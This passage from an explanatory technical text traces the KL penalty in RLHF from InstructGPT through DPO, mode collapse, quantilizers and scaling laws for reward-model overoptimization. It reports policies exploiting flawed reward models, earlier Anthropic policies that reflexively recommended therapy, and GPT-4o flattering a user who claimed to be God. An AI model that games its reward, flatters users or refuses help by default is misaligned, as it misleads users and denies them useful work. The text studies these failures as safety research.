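The final models used β = 0.05. When one summary scores one unit higher than another, the reward model predicts that labelers will prefer it 73% of the time. At this β, a one-unit increase in score offsets the penalty for 20 nats of KL divergence. Moving 20 nats therefore improves the policy's objective whenever the predicted gain exceeds one unit, whether or not labelers would prefer the new summaries.

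Stiennon and colleagues also tried best-of-$N$ sampling, which needs no reinforcement learning. It draws $N$ summaries from the supervised model and keeps the one with the highest score. They calculate its KL divergence from the supervised model as $\log N-(N-1)/N$, which is only 5.2 nats for $N=512$. At the same average reward, labelers found the summaries from best-of-$N$ and PPO similar in quality, although the PPO policy was further from the supervised model. Divergence is therefore an imperfect measure of overoptimization. Some of PPO's divergence apparently changed neither the score nor the quality, but the penalty discourages it anyway.

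### InstructGPT's three stages

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from summaries to almost any written request. The team fine-tuned GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, in sizes up to 175 billion parameters, and called the result InstructGPT.

The first stage was supervised learning. A team of about 40 contractors supplied examples of good responses, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. In the second stage, labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts. A reward model with 6 billion parameters learned to predict the preferred response in every pair, and a ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs. In the third stage, PPO trained the supervised model against the reward model on 31,000 prompts from OpenAI's customers. The full objective is

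$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[\log\pi(x)\right]$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the supervised model, $D$ is the text on which GPT-3 was trained, and $\gamma$ is a weight, not a discount factor. InstructGPT used $\beta = 0.02$ and $\gamma = 27.8$.

The algorithm applies the penalty at each token, as the 2019 code did. Ouyang and colleagues state only one aim for the penalty, which is to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model, and they don't describe it as an entropy bonus.

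The reward model was inaccurate enough that a policy could overoptimize it. Reward models trained on data from four-fifths of the labelers predicted those labelers' choices correctly 72% of the time and the remaining labelers' choices 70% of the time.

Ouyang and colleagues also found direct evidence that the penalty helped. They varied β with the pretraining term in place and had people rate the responses. Ratings were best at about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at 0 and 2, so the pretraining term evidently did not make the penalty redundant. Overall, labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time.

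### What a supervised reference changes

A policy's divergence from the original pretrained model, $\pi_{\mathrm{pre}}$, splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\parallel\pi_{\mathrm{pre}})=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\parallel\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}})+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{pre}}(y)}\right]$$

With the supervised model as the reference, the policy pays only for the first part. Changes that supervised training has already made are free.

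For example, when asked in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 produced more writing prompts instead. Suppose the pretrained model answers such a request 5% of the time and the supervised model 90% of the time. A policy that always answers, and keeps the reference model's relative probabilities among answers, diverges by 3.0 nats if the reference is the pretrained model but by only 0.1 if the reference is the supervised model.

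The new reference is well suited to limiting overoptimization. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons were between responses from supervised models, so a policy close to its supervised reference writes the kind of text the reward model was trained to score. A policy close to the pretrained model might produce a list of prompts, which the reward model had learned less about.

The penalty also keeps the policy close to the contractors' habits and mistakes, which the supervised model has learned. If supervised training damages a skill, the penalty discourages the policy from recovering it. Suppose the pretrained model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and the supervised model 30% of the time. Returning to 60% produces a divergence of 0.19 nats from the supervised model, but would produce none if the pretrained model were the reference.

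Ouyang and colleagues partly guarded against this by training the supervised reference model on the demonstrations for only two epochs (passes through the data), with 10% ordinary pretraining text mixed in. They trained the supervised model whose responses they compared with InstructGPT's for 16 epochs.

InstructGPT's reference is an attempt at the desired behaviour, trained on examples that people wrote for that purpose. This also makes it very different from the reference in the control theory example, which was a drone's uncontrolled drift that nobody had designed.

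### Skills that the penalty did not protect

Reinforcement learning with only the KL penalty made the model worse on several public tests. These are the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included worked examples:

| Test | GPT-3 | KL penalty only | KL penalty and pretraining term |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, questions about a passage | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reasoning about a passage | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
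| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible continuation | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The pretraining term recovered most of the lost performance in these tests. It recovered less without worked examples, and the final model scored 15.2 on DROP, compared with 27.5 for GPT-3.

Ouyang and colleagues call such losses an alignment tax. They want to reduce it because developers might otherwise keep using more capable models that are less aligned with human intentions. They make this safety argument for the pretraining term, not for the KL penalty.

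The InstructGPT paper tested whether a stronger KL penalty could replace the pretraining term in the 1.3-billion-parameter model. The experiment removed that term, used the pretrained model as the reference and raised β as far as 2.0, a hundred times its usual value. At that setting, each nat of divergence subtracts 2 points of reward, which is the advantage a response has when the reward model predicts that labelers will prefer it 88% of the time. The reward fell sharply, but performance on SQuADv2 and DROP still did not recover fully. Using the supervised starting model as the reference gave similar results, so the change of reference does not explain the losses.

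The likely explanation is that the penalty compares the two models only on the training prompts, and questions about a supplied passage made up about 2.6% of customer prompts. But all of a model's behaviour depends on the same weights, so an update that improves advertising copy can also change how the model reads a passage. The penalty measures that change only if such a passage appears in training. The pretraining term, by contrast, trains the model on a broad sample of web text at every update, with eight times as many pretraining examples as responses.

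The direction of the divergence may matter as well. The pretraining term is itself a KL penalty in disguise, with the data first:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[\log\pi(x)]=-H(D)-\mathrm{KL}(D\parallel\pi)$$

The entropy $H(D)$ does not depend on the policy, so maximizing the term minimizes the forward divergence. As with the tails-only coin, that divergence is infinite if the model assigns zero probability to an answer it used to give, while the usual penalty for the same change can be small.

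The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, and a very large penalty can also make training less effective. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that the pretraining data are critical, which fits the first explanation best. In any case, a small KL divergence on one set of prompts does not guarantee that a model keeps its abilities elsewhere.

The pretraining term does not guarantee that performance will hold up over longer training either. When the researchers trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model for twice as long, its scores on both reading tests started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below them.

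### A coefficient of 0.001

A month after InstructGPT, Anthropic published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which used a much smaller penalty. The models had up to 52 billion parameters, and the penalty coefficient was 0.001. Bai, Jones and colleagues write that the penalty probably had very little effect during most of training and "might actually be wholly unnecessary".

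In all three of these papers, a difference in reward is the predicted log odds that people will prefer one response to another, so their coefficients are roughly comparable. The penalty cancels one unit of reward at a divergence of 20 nats in the summarization project, 50 in InstructGPT and 1,000 in Anthropic's assistant. The assistant's divergence typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty subtracted less than 0.1 from the reward. A reward difference of 0.1 corresponds to a predicted preference of only 52.5%.

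Anthropic's reference model also differed, because it was trained by what Anthropic calls context distillation rather than by imitating contractors' demonstrations. The researchers wrote a long prompt that encouraged helpful, honest and harmless answers, then trained the model to behave without the prompt as it had with it. The training loss is also a KL divergence, between the predictions with the prompt and those without it. The resulting model was the starting point for reinforcement learning and the reference for the penalty.

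Bai and colleagues also did not mix in pretraining text. Their smaller models did worse on standard language tests after RLHF, but those with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than before when the prompt contained no worked examples, and as well as before when it did. Size alone can't explain the contrast with InstructGPT, whose largest model had 175 billion parameters and still got worse without the pretraining term. The two projects differed in their data, prompts and reward models, and neither paper isolates the cause. However, the KL penalty was so weak that it is very unlikely to have preserved the larger models' skills.

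Bai and colleagues still found overoptimization. They split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and scored its responses with the other. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores. Larger reward models were less prone to overoptimization. The test probably understates the problem, because two reward models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes.

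With so small a penalty on divergence, the length of training largely determines how far the policy moves, and stopping early can partly substitute for a larger β. Anthropic's main remedy, however, was new data. Roughly every week, people compared responses from the latest policies, and the researchers trained new reward models on the enlarged dataset. In a controlled experiment with equal amounts of data, people preferred the policy whose reward model had been trained partly on these newer comparisons. The 2017 work on robots and Atari games had used the same remedy.

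Some overoptimized responses are fluent. Many of Anthropic's earlier policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attribute this to optimizing too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A bland refusal scores well on harmlessness and is easy to learn, so they trained on a larger share of prompts that called for help. As with the copied summaries of 2019, a larger KL coefficient would have helped little, because cautious advice is fairly likely under a reference policy trained to be harmless.

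A later, more public case came in April 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-4o congratulated a user on "claiming not just connection to God but identity as God". RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* attributes this to a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had overpowered the model's main rewards. Users in comparison tests had preferred the new version, so the faulty signal came from people's own reactions.

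### Reward and the square root of the divergence

Bai and colleagues found that, during much of training, the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model.

Their explanation is that the divergence is zero at the start and cannot be negative, so for small changes it grows with the square of the change. The reward grows in direct proportion, because the starting model was not already at a maximum of the reward. To see the size of the effect, multiply each reference probability by $1+\epsilon f(y)$, where $f$ averages zero under the reference and $\epsilon$ is small. Then

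$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\epsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[f^2],\qquad\text{gain}=\epsilon\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[rf]\;\lesssim\;\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the reference. The largest gain comes from making $f$ proportional to the reward minus its average, which is exponential reweighting for a large β. With σ = 1, this is the frontier that applied to Gaussian rewards in the 2019 experiments.

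Bai and colleagues infer that most of their training stayed in the region of small changes. The square-root relation alone does not establish this, because with Gaussian rewards it holds along the optimal frontier however far the policy moves. They also suggest, more speculatively, that the straight line might be an upper bound on the reward, but this cannot hold for every reward. For example, suppose one response in a thousand has reward 1 and the rest have 0. A policy that always gives the good response has a divergence of 6.9 nats and gains almost 1, while the line predicts a gain of about 0.12.

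The relation also shows why a coefficient of 0.001 does so little. Suppose the reward rises by 3 units over the first 100 nats. The hundredth nat then still adds about 0.015 to the reward, 15 times the penalty it incurs. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the reward minus the penalty would stop rising at about 56 nats.

Bai and colleagues propose using the relation to predict how far a policy must move to reach a given reward. They also suggest that training on the straight part of the curve selects among behaviours the model already has, while a departure from the straight line might indicate new skills. If so, measuring the divergence could help developers notice unexpected behaviour during training, even if the penalty were zero.

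### How the control literature dropped out of the citations

Ziegler and colleagues had credited the penalty to Jaques's papers of 2017 and 2019. Stiennon and colleagues credit it only to the 2019 paper, on dialogue. They mention the 2017 paper, *Sequence Tutor*, which took KL control from Todorov and Kappen, only as an example of reinforcement learning on automatic scores. They cite neither Todorov nor Kappen.

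Two years later, Ouyang and colleagues say they compute the penalty the same way as Stiennon and colleagues. They cite Jaques's dialogue paper as an earlier use of human feedback, not as a source for the penalty. Bai and colleagues likewise cite only the summarization paper for it. To trace the penalty from either 2022 paper back to the control theorists, a reader has to go through the summarization paper and then Jaques's work, where the penalty is still called KL control.

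## Penalized fine-tuning as Bayesian inference

Two months after InstructGPT, Korbak and colleagues argued that a language model needs the KL penalty even if its reward is perfect. They describe training with the penalty as a form of Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior.

### One best answer makes a poor language model

Reinforcement learning trains a policy to choose the best action, but a language model should produce a range of texts. An unpenalized policy would collapse onto its top-scoring responses even with better exploration, which would only help it find them sooner.

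Korbak and colleagues argue that the full distribution is useful even in translation or summarization, where one might want only the best output, because it shows the model's uncertainty and because the single most likely output is often poor.

"RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference" lists studies of translation, dialogue and code generation in which training on reward alone made text less fluent and less varied. Its argument against training on reward alone concerns the optimal policy, though, and a training run can stop long before reaching it. Anthropic's 2022 assistant, for example, gave useful answers despite a very weak KL penalty.

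### From reward to posterior

To turn reward into evidence, Korbak and colleagues introduce a yes-or-no variable $O$ for whether a response is "optimal", and define its probability through the reward:

$$p(O=1\mid y)=e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

A probability cannot exceed 1, so the reward must be zero or negative. A designer can arrange this by subtracting a constant from any reward that has a maximum. Bayes' rule then gives the distribution of responses, given that $O=1$:

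$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{p(O=1)}$$

This is exponential reweighting, with $p(O=1)$ as the normalizer $Z$. As the derivation for a single choice showed, the penalized reward of any policy $\pi$ is $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\parallel\pi^*)$ below its maximum, so maximizing the penalized reward is the same as minimizing the divergence from the posterior $\pi^*$. This holds even if the model can represent only some distributions. The best available policy is then the one with the smallest divergence from the posterior.

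Statisticians call this variational inference, which means approximating a posterior with the closest member of a more manageable family of distributions. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) points out that the proof is mathematically the same as the standard justification of variational inference.

### Evidence that nobody observed

The posterior is easiest to accept when the reward is a log probability. Suppose the reference model writes text A with probability 0.6 and text B with probability 0.4, and readers find A inoffensive 50% of the time and B 90% of the time. If the rewards are the logarithms of those rates and β = 1, the posterior gives A a probability of 0.45 and B a probability of 0.55. Someone who sampled texts from the reference model, showed each to a reader and kept only those the reader found inoffensive would collect A and B in the same proportions.

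At β = 0.1, the probability of A falls to 0.004. The formula raises each pass rate to the tenth power, as if ten independent readers had all approved the text, although there is only one score. InstructGPT's β of 0.02 counts each score 50 times. Differences in its reward are log odds of preference, so if 60% of labelers prefer one response to another, the formula multiplies the odds of the preferred response relative to the other by $1.5^{50}$, or about 600 million.

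No observation determines which power the designer should use. Korbak and colleagues derive the posterior for β = 1 and remark that other values can be absorbed into the reward. That is correct, but the designer must still choose how strong the evidence is. They acknowledge that the Bayesian account so far gives little guidance on such settings.

The likelihood is also stipulated. Levine chooses $e^r$ as the probability of optimality, whereas the probability of a measurement in a hidden Markov model describes a sensor, and an engineer can check it against data. *Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2010) likewise chooses the likelihood of an achieved task to match the cost, and treats the achievement as observed although nobody has observed it. Subtracting a further constant from every reward changes $p(O=1)$ but not the posterior, so the probability that a response is optimal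 has no definite value.

Rejection sampling makes $O$ a real event, the acceptance of a response. The sampler draws a response from the reference, accepts it with probability $e^{(r-r_{\max})/\beta}$, and otherwise draws again. The accepted responses follow $\pi^*$ exactly, and a smaller $\beta$ makes the sampler stricter. This gives the posterior a concrete meaning, but no reason to prefer one value of $\beta$ to another.

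Safety researchers nevertheless found the Bayesian interpretation useful. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) treats the reward as the log likelihood and uses the strength of the penalty to set the size of the update, so a stronger penalty produces a smaller update.

### What the control theorists already had

At β = 1, Korbak and colleagues' 2022 result is the same as the one Kappen and colleagues published in 2009, with responses in place of trajectories and negative rewards in place of costs. Todorov had published his duality between control and estimation in 2008. Korbak and colleagues present their derivation as an application of Levine's framework and cite neither Kappen nor Todorov.

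They add that developers want a language model's output to be varied, and that the prior supplies this variety. Kappen and colleagues turned control into inference for a different purpose, which was to compute controls with inference algorithms. They had no objection to a deterministic optimum, since a robot needs only one good movement.

The Bayesian view also separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of approximating it. For example, filtering samples from the reference model and fine-tuning its weights are two ways to approximate the same posterior. When a model turns out badly, a developer can then ask whether the target was wrong or the approximation was poor.

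Korbak and colleagues go further and doubt that reinforcement learning is the right framework. They argue that reward maximization degenerates without a divergence term, while minimizing the forward divergence from a target works well and is not equivalent to reinforcement learning. They conclude that RLHF succeeds because it minimizes a divergence. But the target still has to encode people's preferences, usually through a reward, so the comparison does not make the reward less important.

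### Direct preference optimization

The closed form soon had a practical use. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved it for the reward instead of the policy. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$,

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The normalizer $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which is far too large to compute. However, the usual model of human comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, depends only on the difference between two rewards. Two answers to the same prompt share the same $Z(x)$, so it cancels. If $y_w$ is the answer that people preferred and $y_l$ the other one,

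$$P(y_w\succ y_l)=\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts the model in training in place of $\pi^*$ and adjusts its weights to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. This replaces both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning with a single classification problem, and the model does not have to generate text during training.

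The substitution does not restrict which preferences the method can represent. Adding a constant to all rewards for the same prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, adding such a constant for each prompt can put any reward function in the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$.

The DPO objective has no penalty term, but it keeps β and the reference policy. Suppose people prefer one answer to another 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1. To predict this, the model must multiply the reference's odds between the two answers by $e^{1/\beta}$. This factor is 7.4 at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1, so a larger β still keeps the policy closer to the reference.

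*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit in the use of the reference model. In practice, the constraint is weaker than this suggests. If the data contain only one judgement of a pair of responses, the loss on that pair keeps falling as the model widens the gap between their log-probabilities, whatever the value of β. Only conflicting judgements, the limits of the model or the end of training will stop the gap from growing.

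The loss also depends only on the difference between the two log ratios. Halving the preferred answer's probability and dividing the other answer's probability by 100 gives the same loss as making the preferred answer 50 times as likely and leaving the other unchanged. In the first case, the lost probability goes to answers that nobody compared.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on generating positive film reviews, with a classifier's score as the true reward. Across 22 training runs with various methods, DPO got the highest reward at every divergence from the reference, even compared with PPO trained on the true reward. DPO and PPO share an optimum, so the difference came from how well each one approached it.

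GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries of Reddit posts above human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. When human judges compared the two methods directly, they chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. The models had at most 6 billion parameters, and Rafailov and colleagues left open how overoptimization appears without a separate reward model.

"Direct Preference Optimization" (DPO) credits the closed form to earlier reinforcement-learning research, including a 2007 paper on robot control by Peters and Schaal, and credits the penalized objective to Jaques. It does not cite the Bayesian paper by Korbak, Perez and Buckley. The DPO method relies on the algebra of the optimum and does not require interpreting the reward as evidence.

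### When the posterior itself is narrow

Korbak and colleagues credit the penalty with preserving variety, but strong enough evidence overwhelms any prior. GX-Chen and colleagues showed in 2025 that this happens at common settings. At β = 0.001, each score is multiplied by 1,000 in the posterior's exponent, so a reward gap of 0.1 changes the odds by a factor of about $10^{43}$. A model trained to match this posterior exactly would have almost no variety. In the ICLR 2026 version of their paper, they write that the objective causes the collapse whatever algorithm optimizes it.

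Another problem is that β does not affect the odds between equally rewarded answers, so a correct answer that the reference rarely gives stays rare relative to the others. GX-Chen and colleagues count a target as diverse only if every high-reward answer has a high probability.

In one experiment, a language model with 3 billion parameters was trained to write either "1" or "2", with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across penalty coefficients from 0.001 to 0.03, the model ended up producing only one of the numbers in all but one run, usually "1", which the original model already favoured.

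The shape of the target explains only part of this result. With equal rewards, "1" remains more likely than "2" under the target, by the same ratio as in the reference. Yet some runs evidently settled on "2", so training must also have departed from the target.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward to make the target diverse. They pick an anchor $z$, the answer most likely under the reference among those whose reward is above a threshold. Every other answer above the threshold then receives

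$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

In the optimal policy, the last term cancels the reference probability of $y$, so all the good answers become equally likely. If the reference writes "1" four times as often as "2", then at β = 0.03 a bonus of only 0.04 for "2" makes the two equally likely. With this change, many runs produced both numbers about equally often. On open-ended questions, the same method raised the score from a reward model not used in training, but the gains in variety were small, and one measure of variety fell slightly.

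The method also loses some of the protection the reference provided. If the reward model mistakenly scores a string of gibberish above the threshold, the new target makes that string as likely as the best ordinary answer.

### Where the variety goes

Papers from 2026 disagree about the cause of collapse. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) blames the reverse direction of the divergence, which tends to favour a single peak of the target. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this common view holds when the policy is too inflexible to match the target, and that penalties in either direction can have narrow or diverse optima. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward collapse to the expected reward itself, which the KL term only opposes. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability.

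*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) addresses the same question for answers that pass or fail a check, without citing GX-Chen and colleagues. As β approaches zero, the target approaches the reference conditioned on passing, which is ordinary Bayesian conditioning on an event that a checker can observe. Dymetman regards this as the natural target because it preserves the reference's odds among correct answers. By the standard of GX-Chen and colleagues, it can still be too narrow, since a rare correct answer stays rare.

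Dymetman attributes the problem to approximating the target. In his example, each sequence has three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and passes if its first and last symbols match. The policy chooses each symbol based only on the previous one, so it cannot represent the ideal target. At β = 0.2, the optimized policy puts 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1, it puts 97% on 000 alone, although the ideal target gives about half its probability to the six passing sequences that mix symbols.

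A policy of the same type can get much closer to the ideal target in forward KL divergence, but it passes the check only 39% of the time, barely more than the reference's 35%. In this small model, then, the policy gains variety largely by giving up correctness. Dymetman found that even a policy that could represent the target exactly collapsed at small β when training started from the reference. Starting from a solution for a larger β substantially reduced the collapse.

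Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, identify random sampling as a further cause of entropy loss. Suppose a model writes "1" or "2" with equal probability $p=\tfrac12$, and each round of training refits it to ten of its own samples. On average $p$ stays at one half, but the expected value of $p(1-p)$ falls by a tenth each round. After 20 rounds it is 12% of its starting value, and most runs are close to one answer or the other. Huang and colleagues prove that, under a condition on the shape of the entropy, sampling noise lowers the expected entropy even though no update favours either answer.

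Drift of this kind could explain why some runs in the number-writing experiment settled on "2". A penalty towards a fixed reference counteracts this drift, but only weakly when β is small. If the reference writes "1" four times as often as "2", a policy that always writes "2" has a divergence of 1.6 nats from the ideal mixture of the two. At β = 0.03, this divergence lowers the objective by 0.05, while the reward for any correct answer is 1. Huang and colleagues propose a conditional KL penalty, which acts on the distribution among correct answers and leaves the model freer to become correct more often.

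## From a price on control to a safety limit

Another argument for the penalty is that limiting divergence from the reference policy limits harm. Suppose the reward is a flawed proxy for what people want, but the reference policy behaves acceptably. A policy can raise its score by doing better or by exploiting the flaws. An acceptable reference policy rarely uses harmful exploits, so a policy that relies on them must diverge from it. The argument is attractive mainly because nobody has to know in advance what the exploits are.

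The mathematics supports this up to a point. If a bad outcome has probability $p$ under the reference and $q$ under the policy, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\parallel\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\ge q\log\frac qp+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

If an outcome has a probability of one in a million under the reference, a KL limit of 0.1 nats keeps its probability under the policy below about 1.2%. A limit of 1 nat allows up to 9.5%, and a limit of 10 nats, the target in the 2019 sentiment experiments, allows up to 76%. These are worst cases. A typical policy may give the outcome a much lower probability, but the KL limit alone does not guarantee that.

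### Quantilizers

Safety researchers worried about flawed objectives before anyone applied RLHF to language models. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) listed reward hacking among the accidents that can follow from a wrong objective function. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who co-wrote it, later worked on the 2019 fine-tuning of GPT-2.

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, had already proposed a remedy that relies on a trusted reference. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes her "quantilizer", which starts from a distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction, so a 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests building one by sampling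 from a suitably conditioned generative model.

A 0.1-quantilizer makes no action more than ten times as likely as the reference does, so its expected cost is at most ten times the reference's for any hidden cost that is never negative. Taylor also proved that quantilization is the best strategy among those with this kind of guarantee. A commenter on *Explained Simply*, a forum introduction to quantilizers, argues that this optimality theorem is the important part of the work, because RLHF already has a term that keeps the policy near a base policy.

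A quantilizer limits rare outcomes much more tightly than a KL limit does, because it caps the ratio of each outcome's new probability to its original one, while a KL limit only constrains the average logarithm of that ratio. A 0.01-quantilizer has a divergence of log 100, or 4.6 nats, and can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million outcome to at most one in 10,000. Another policy with the same divergence could raise it to 38%.

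A KL penalty, unlike a limit, has a further weakness. Suppose the reference samples uniformly from a million ordinary answers, scored from 0 to 10, and one harmful answer that the reward model mistakenly scores at 1,000. A 0.01-quantilizer gives the harmful answer about one time in 10,000. With a KL penalty, β must exceed about 72 before the harmful answer becomes less likely than all the others combined. At that β, the best ordinary answer is only 1.15 times as likely as the worst, so training achieves almost nothing.

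MIRI notes that quantilizers depend strongly on the choice of reference and behave poorly in repeated games. One reason is that increases in probability multiply across choices. A 0.1-quantilizer can make a single action 10 times as likely as the reference does, so it can make a particular sequence of ten actions $10^{10}$ times as likely.

### Divergence as a budget

In 2022, OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* used the KL divergence to measure how much optimization a policy has undergone. Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being good when people make it a target.

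In settings such as summarization, OpenAI had typically been able to reach a KL divergence of about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before the true objective started to decrease. Best-of-$n$ sampling would need an $n$ of about 60,000 to reach the same divergence. OpenAI hoped that better reward models would allow much larger divergences. On this view, how far a policy can safely diverge depends on the quality of the reward model.

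Later papers describe the KL penalty itself as a safety limit. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write that its main purpose in RLHF is to limit the consequences of errors in the reward model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) describe the idea behind penalizing divergence from a trusted policy with the principle in their title, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. Both papers then criticize this idea.

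### Which results carry over from control

The formula is the same as in optimal control, but almost every premise has changed:

| | Optimal control | Safety reading |
|---|---|---|
| Reward or cost | Correct by assumption | A proxy with errors |
| Reference | Physics, with no claim that it is good | A model whose behaviour people accept |
| Coefficient | Follows from the noise and the cost of control | The developer's choice, usually by trial and error |
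| Divergence | A price for effort, such as fuel | A budget for departing from trusted behaviour |

In Kappen's problems the noise $\nu$ and the control cost $R$ fix the coefficient at $\lambda=\nu R$, so a designer who changed only the coefficient would be solving a different problem. In the safety reading, divergence is not bad in itself, but all of it counts against the budget, whether it comes from a harmless change of style or from an exploit.

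The optimum has the same form in reinforcement learning from human feedback as in optimal control. Exponentially reweighting the reference policy still maximizes the penalized reward, and the resulting policy still has the highest expected reward of any policy with the same KL divergence from the reference. These theorems hold for any reward the designer writes down, including the reversed reward of 2019.

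Claims about true quality need new premises. Write the proxy reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true quality and $X$ is the error. Some or all of a policy's gain in $U$ may come from $X$. The identity that Petersen used for an adversary in robust control limits how much. If the error is Gaussian under the reference, with standard deviation $s$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[X]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[X]\le s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\parallel\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

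Suppose the proxy is Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and $s$ is 0.5. At 8 nats, the optimal policy gains 4 points of proxy reward, of which at most 2 can be error, so true quality rises by at least 2. This guaranteed rise grows without limit as the policy moves further from the reference policy. In the 2020 summarization project, however, people's ratings eventually fell, so at least one of these premises must have failed there.

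### Gold and proxy rewards

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this decline without the expense of human labels. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers and called its score the gold reward. After labelling 100,000 pairs of responses with this model, they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the labels. They then optimized policies against the proxies and tracked the gold reward.

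If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants, the gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

Both curves rise and then fall. The gain returns to zero when the divergence reaches four times its value at the peak for best-of-$n$, and about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 10 nats.

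Larger proxy models had a smaller $b$, meaning a milder decline. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent Gaussian noise, selecting for the proxy would raise the gold reward less than expected but never lower it. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in gold reward mainly to responses outside the range of the proxy's training data. For instance, longer answers may be better throughout the training data but stop improving beyond some length.

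These runs used no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one and varied its coefficient, policies at a given divergence earned more proxy reward but no measurably higher gold reward. The penalty made the gold reward settle earlier, much as stopping the run early would have done.

The theorem guarantees the most proxy reward for each level of divergence, and the penalty did improve that trade-off in the experiment. The improvement did not extend to the gold reward, which the theorem does not cover. The experiment therefore supports limiting how far a policy moves, but gives no reason to prefer a penalty to early stopping. Gao and colleagues caution that the result may be particularly sensitive to training settings. They also could not explain why PPO's own limit on each update seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

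As in the 2020 summarization project, reinforcement learning reached a much higher KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement. It also reached a higher divergence for the same damage, so one limit can't suit every method. Gao and colleagues add that a small, well-aimed change could greatly alter behaviour while keeping divergence within a low limit.

The study has two further limits that matter for safety. The gold reward was itself a model, so the study did not measure the gap between what labelers choose and what people really want. The policies of 2022 were also too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for policies that can.

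### Rare answers with enormous scores

Kwa and colleagues study reward errors that are not Gaussian. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential in $t$. They prove that if rewards under the reference are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward while its divergence from the reference is arbitrarily close to zero.

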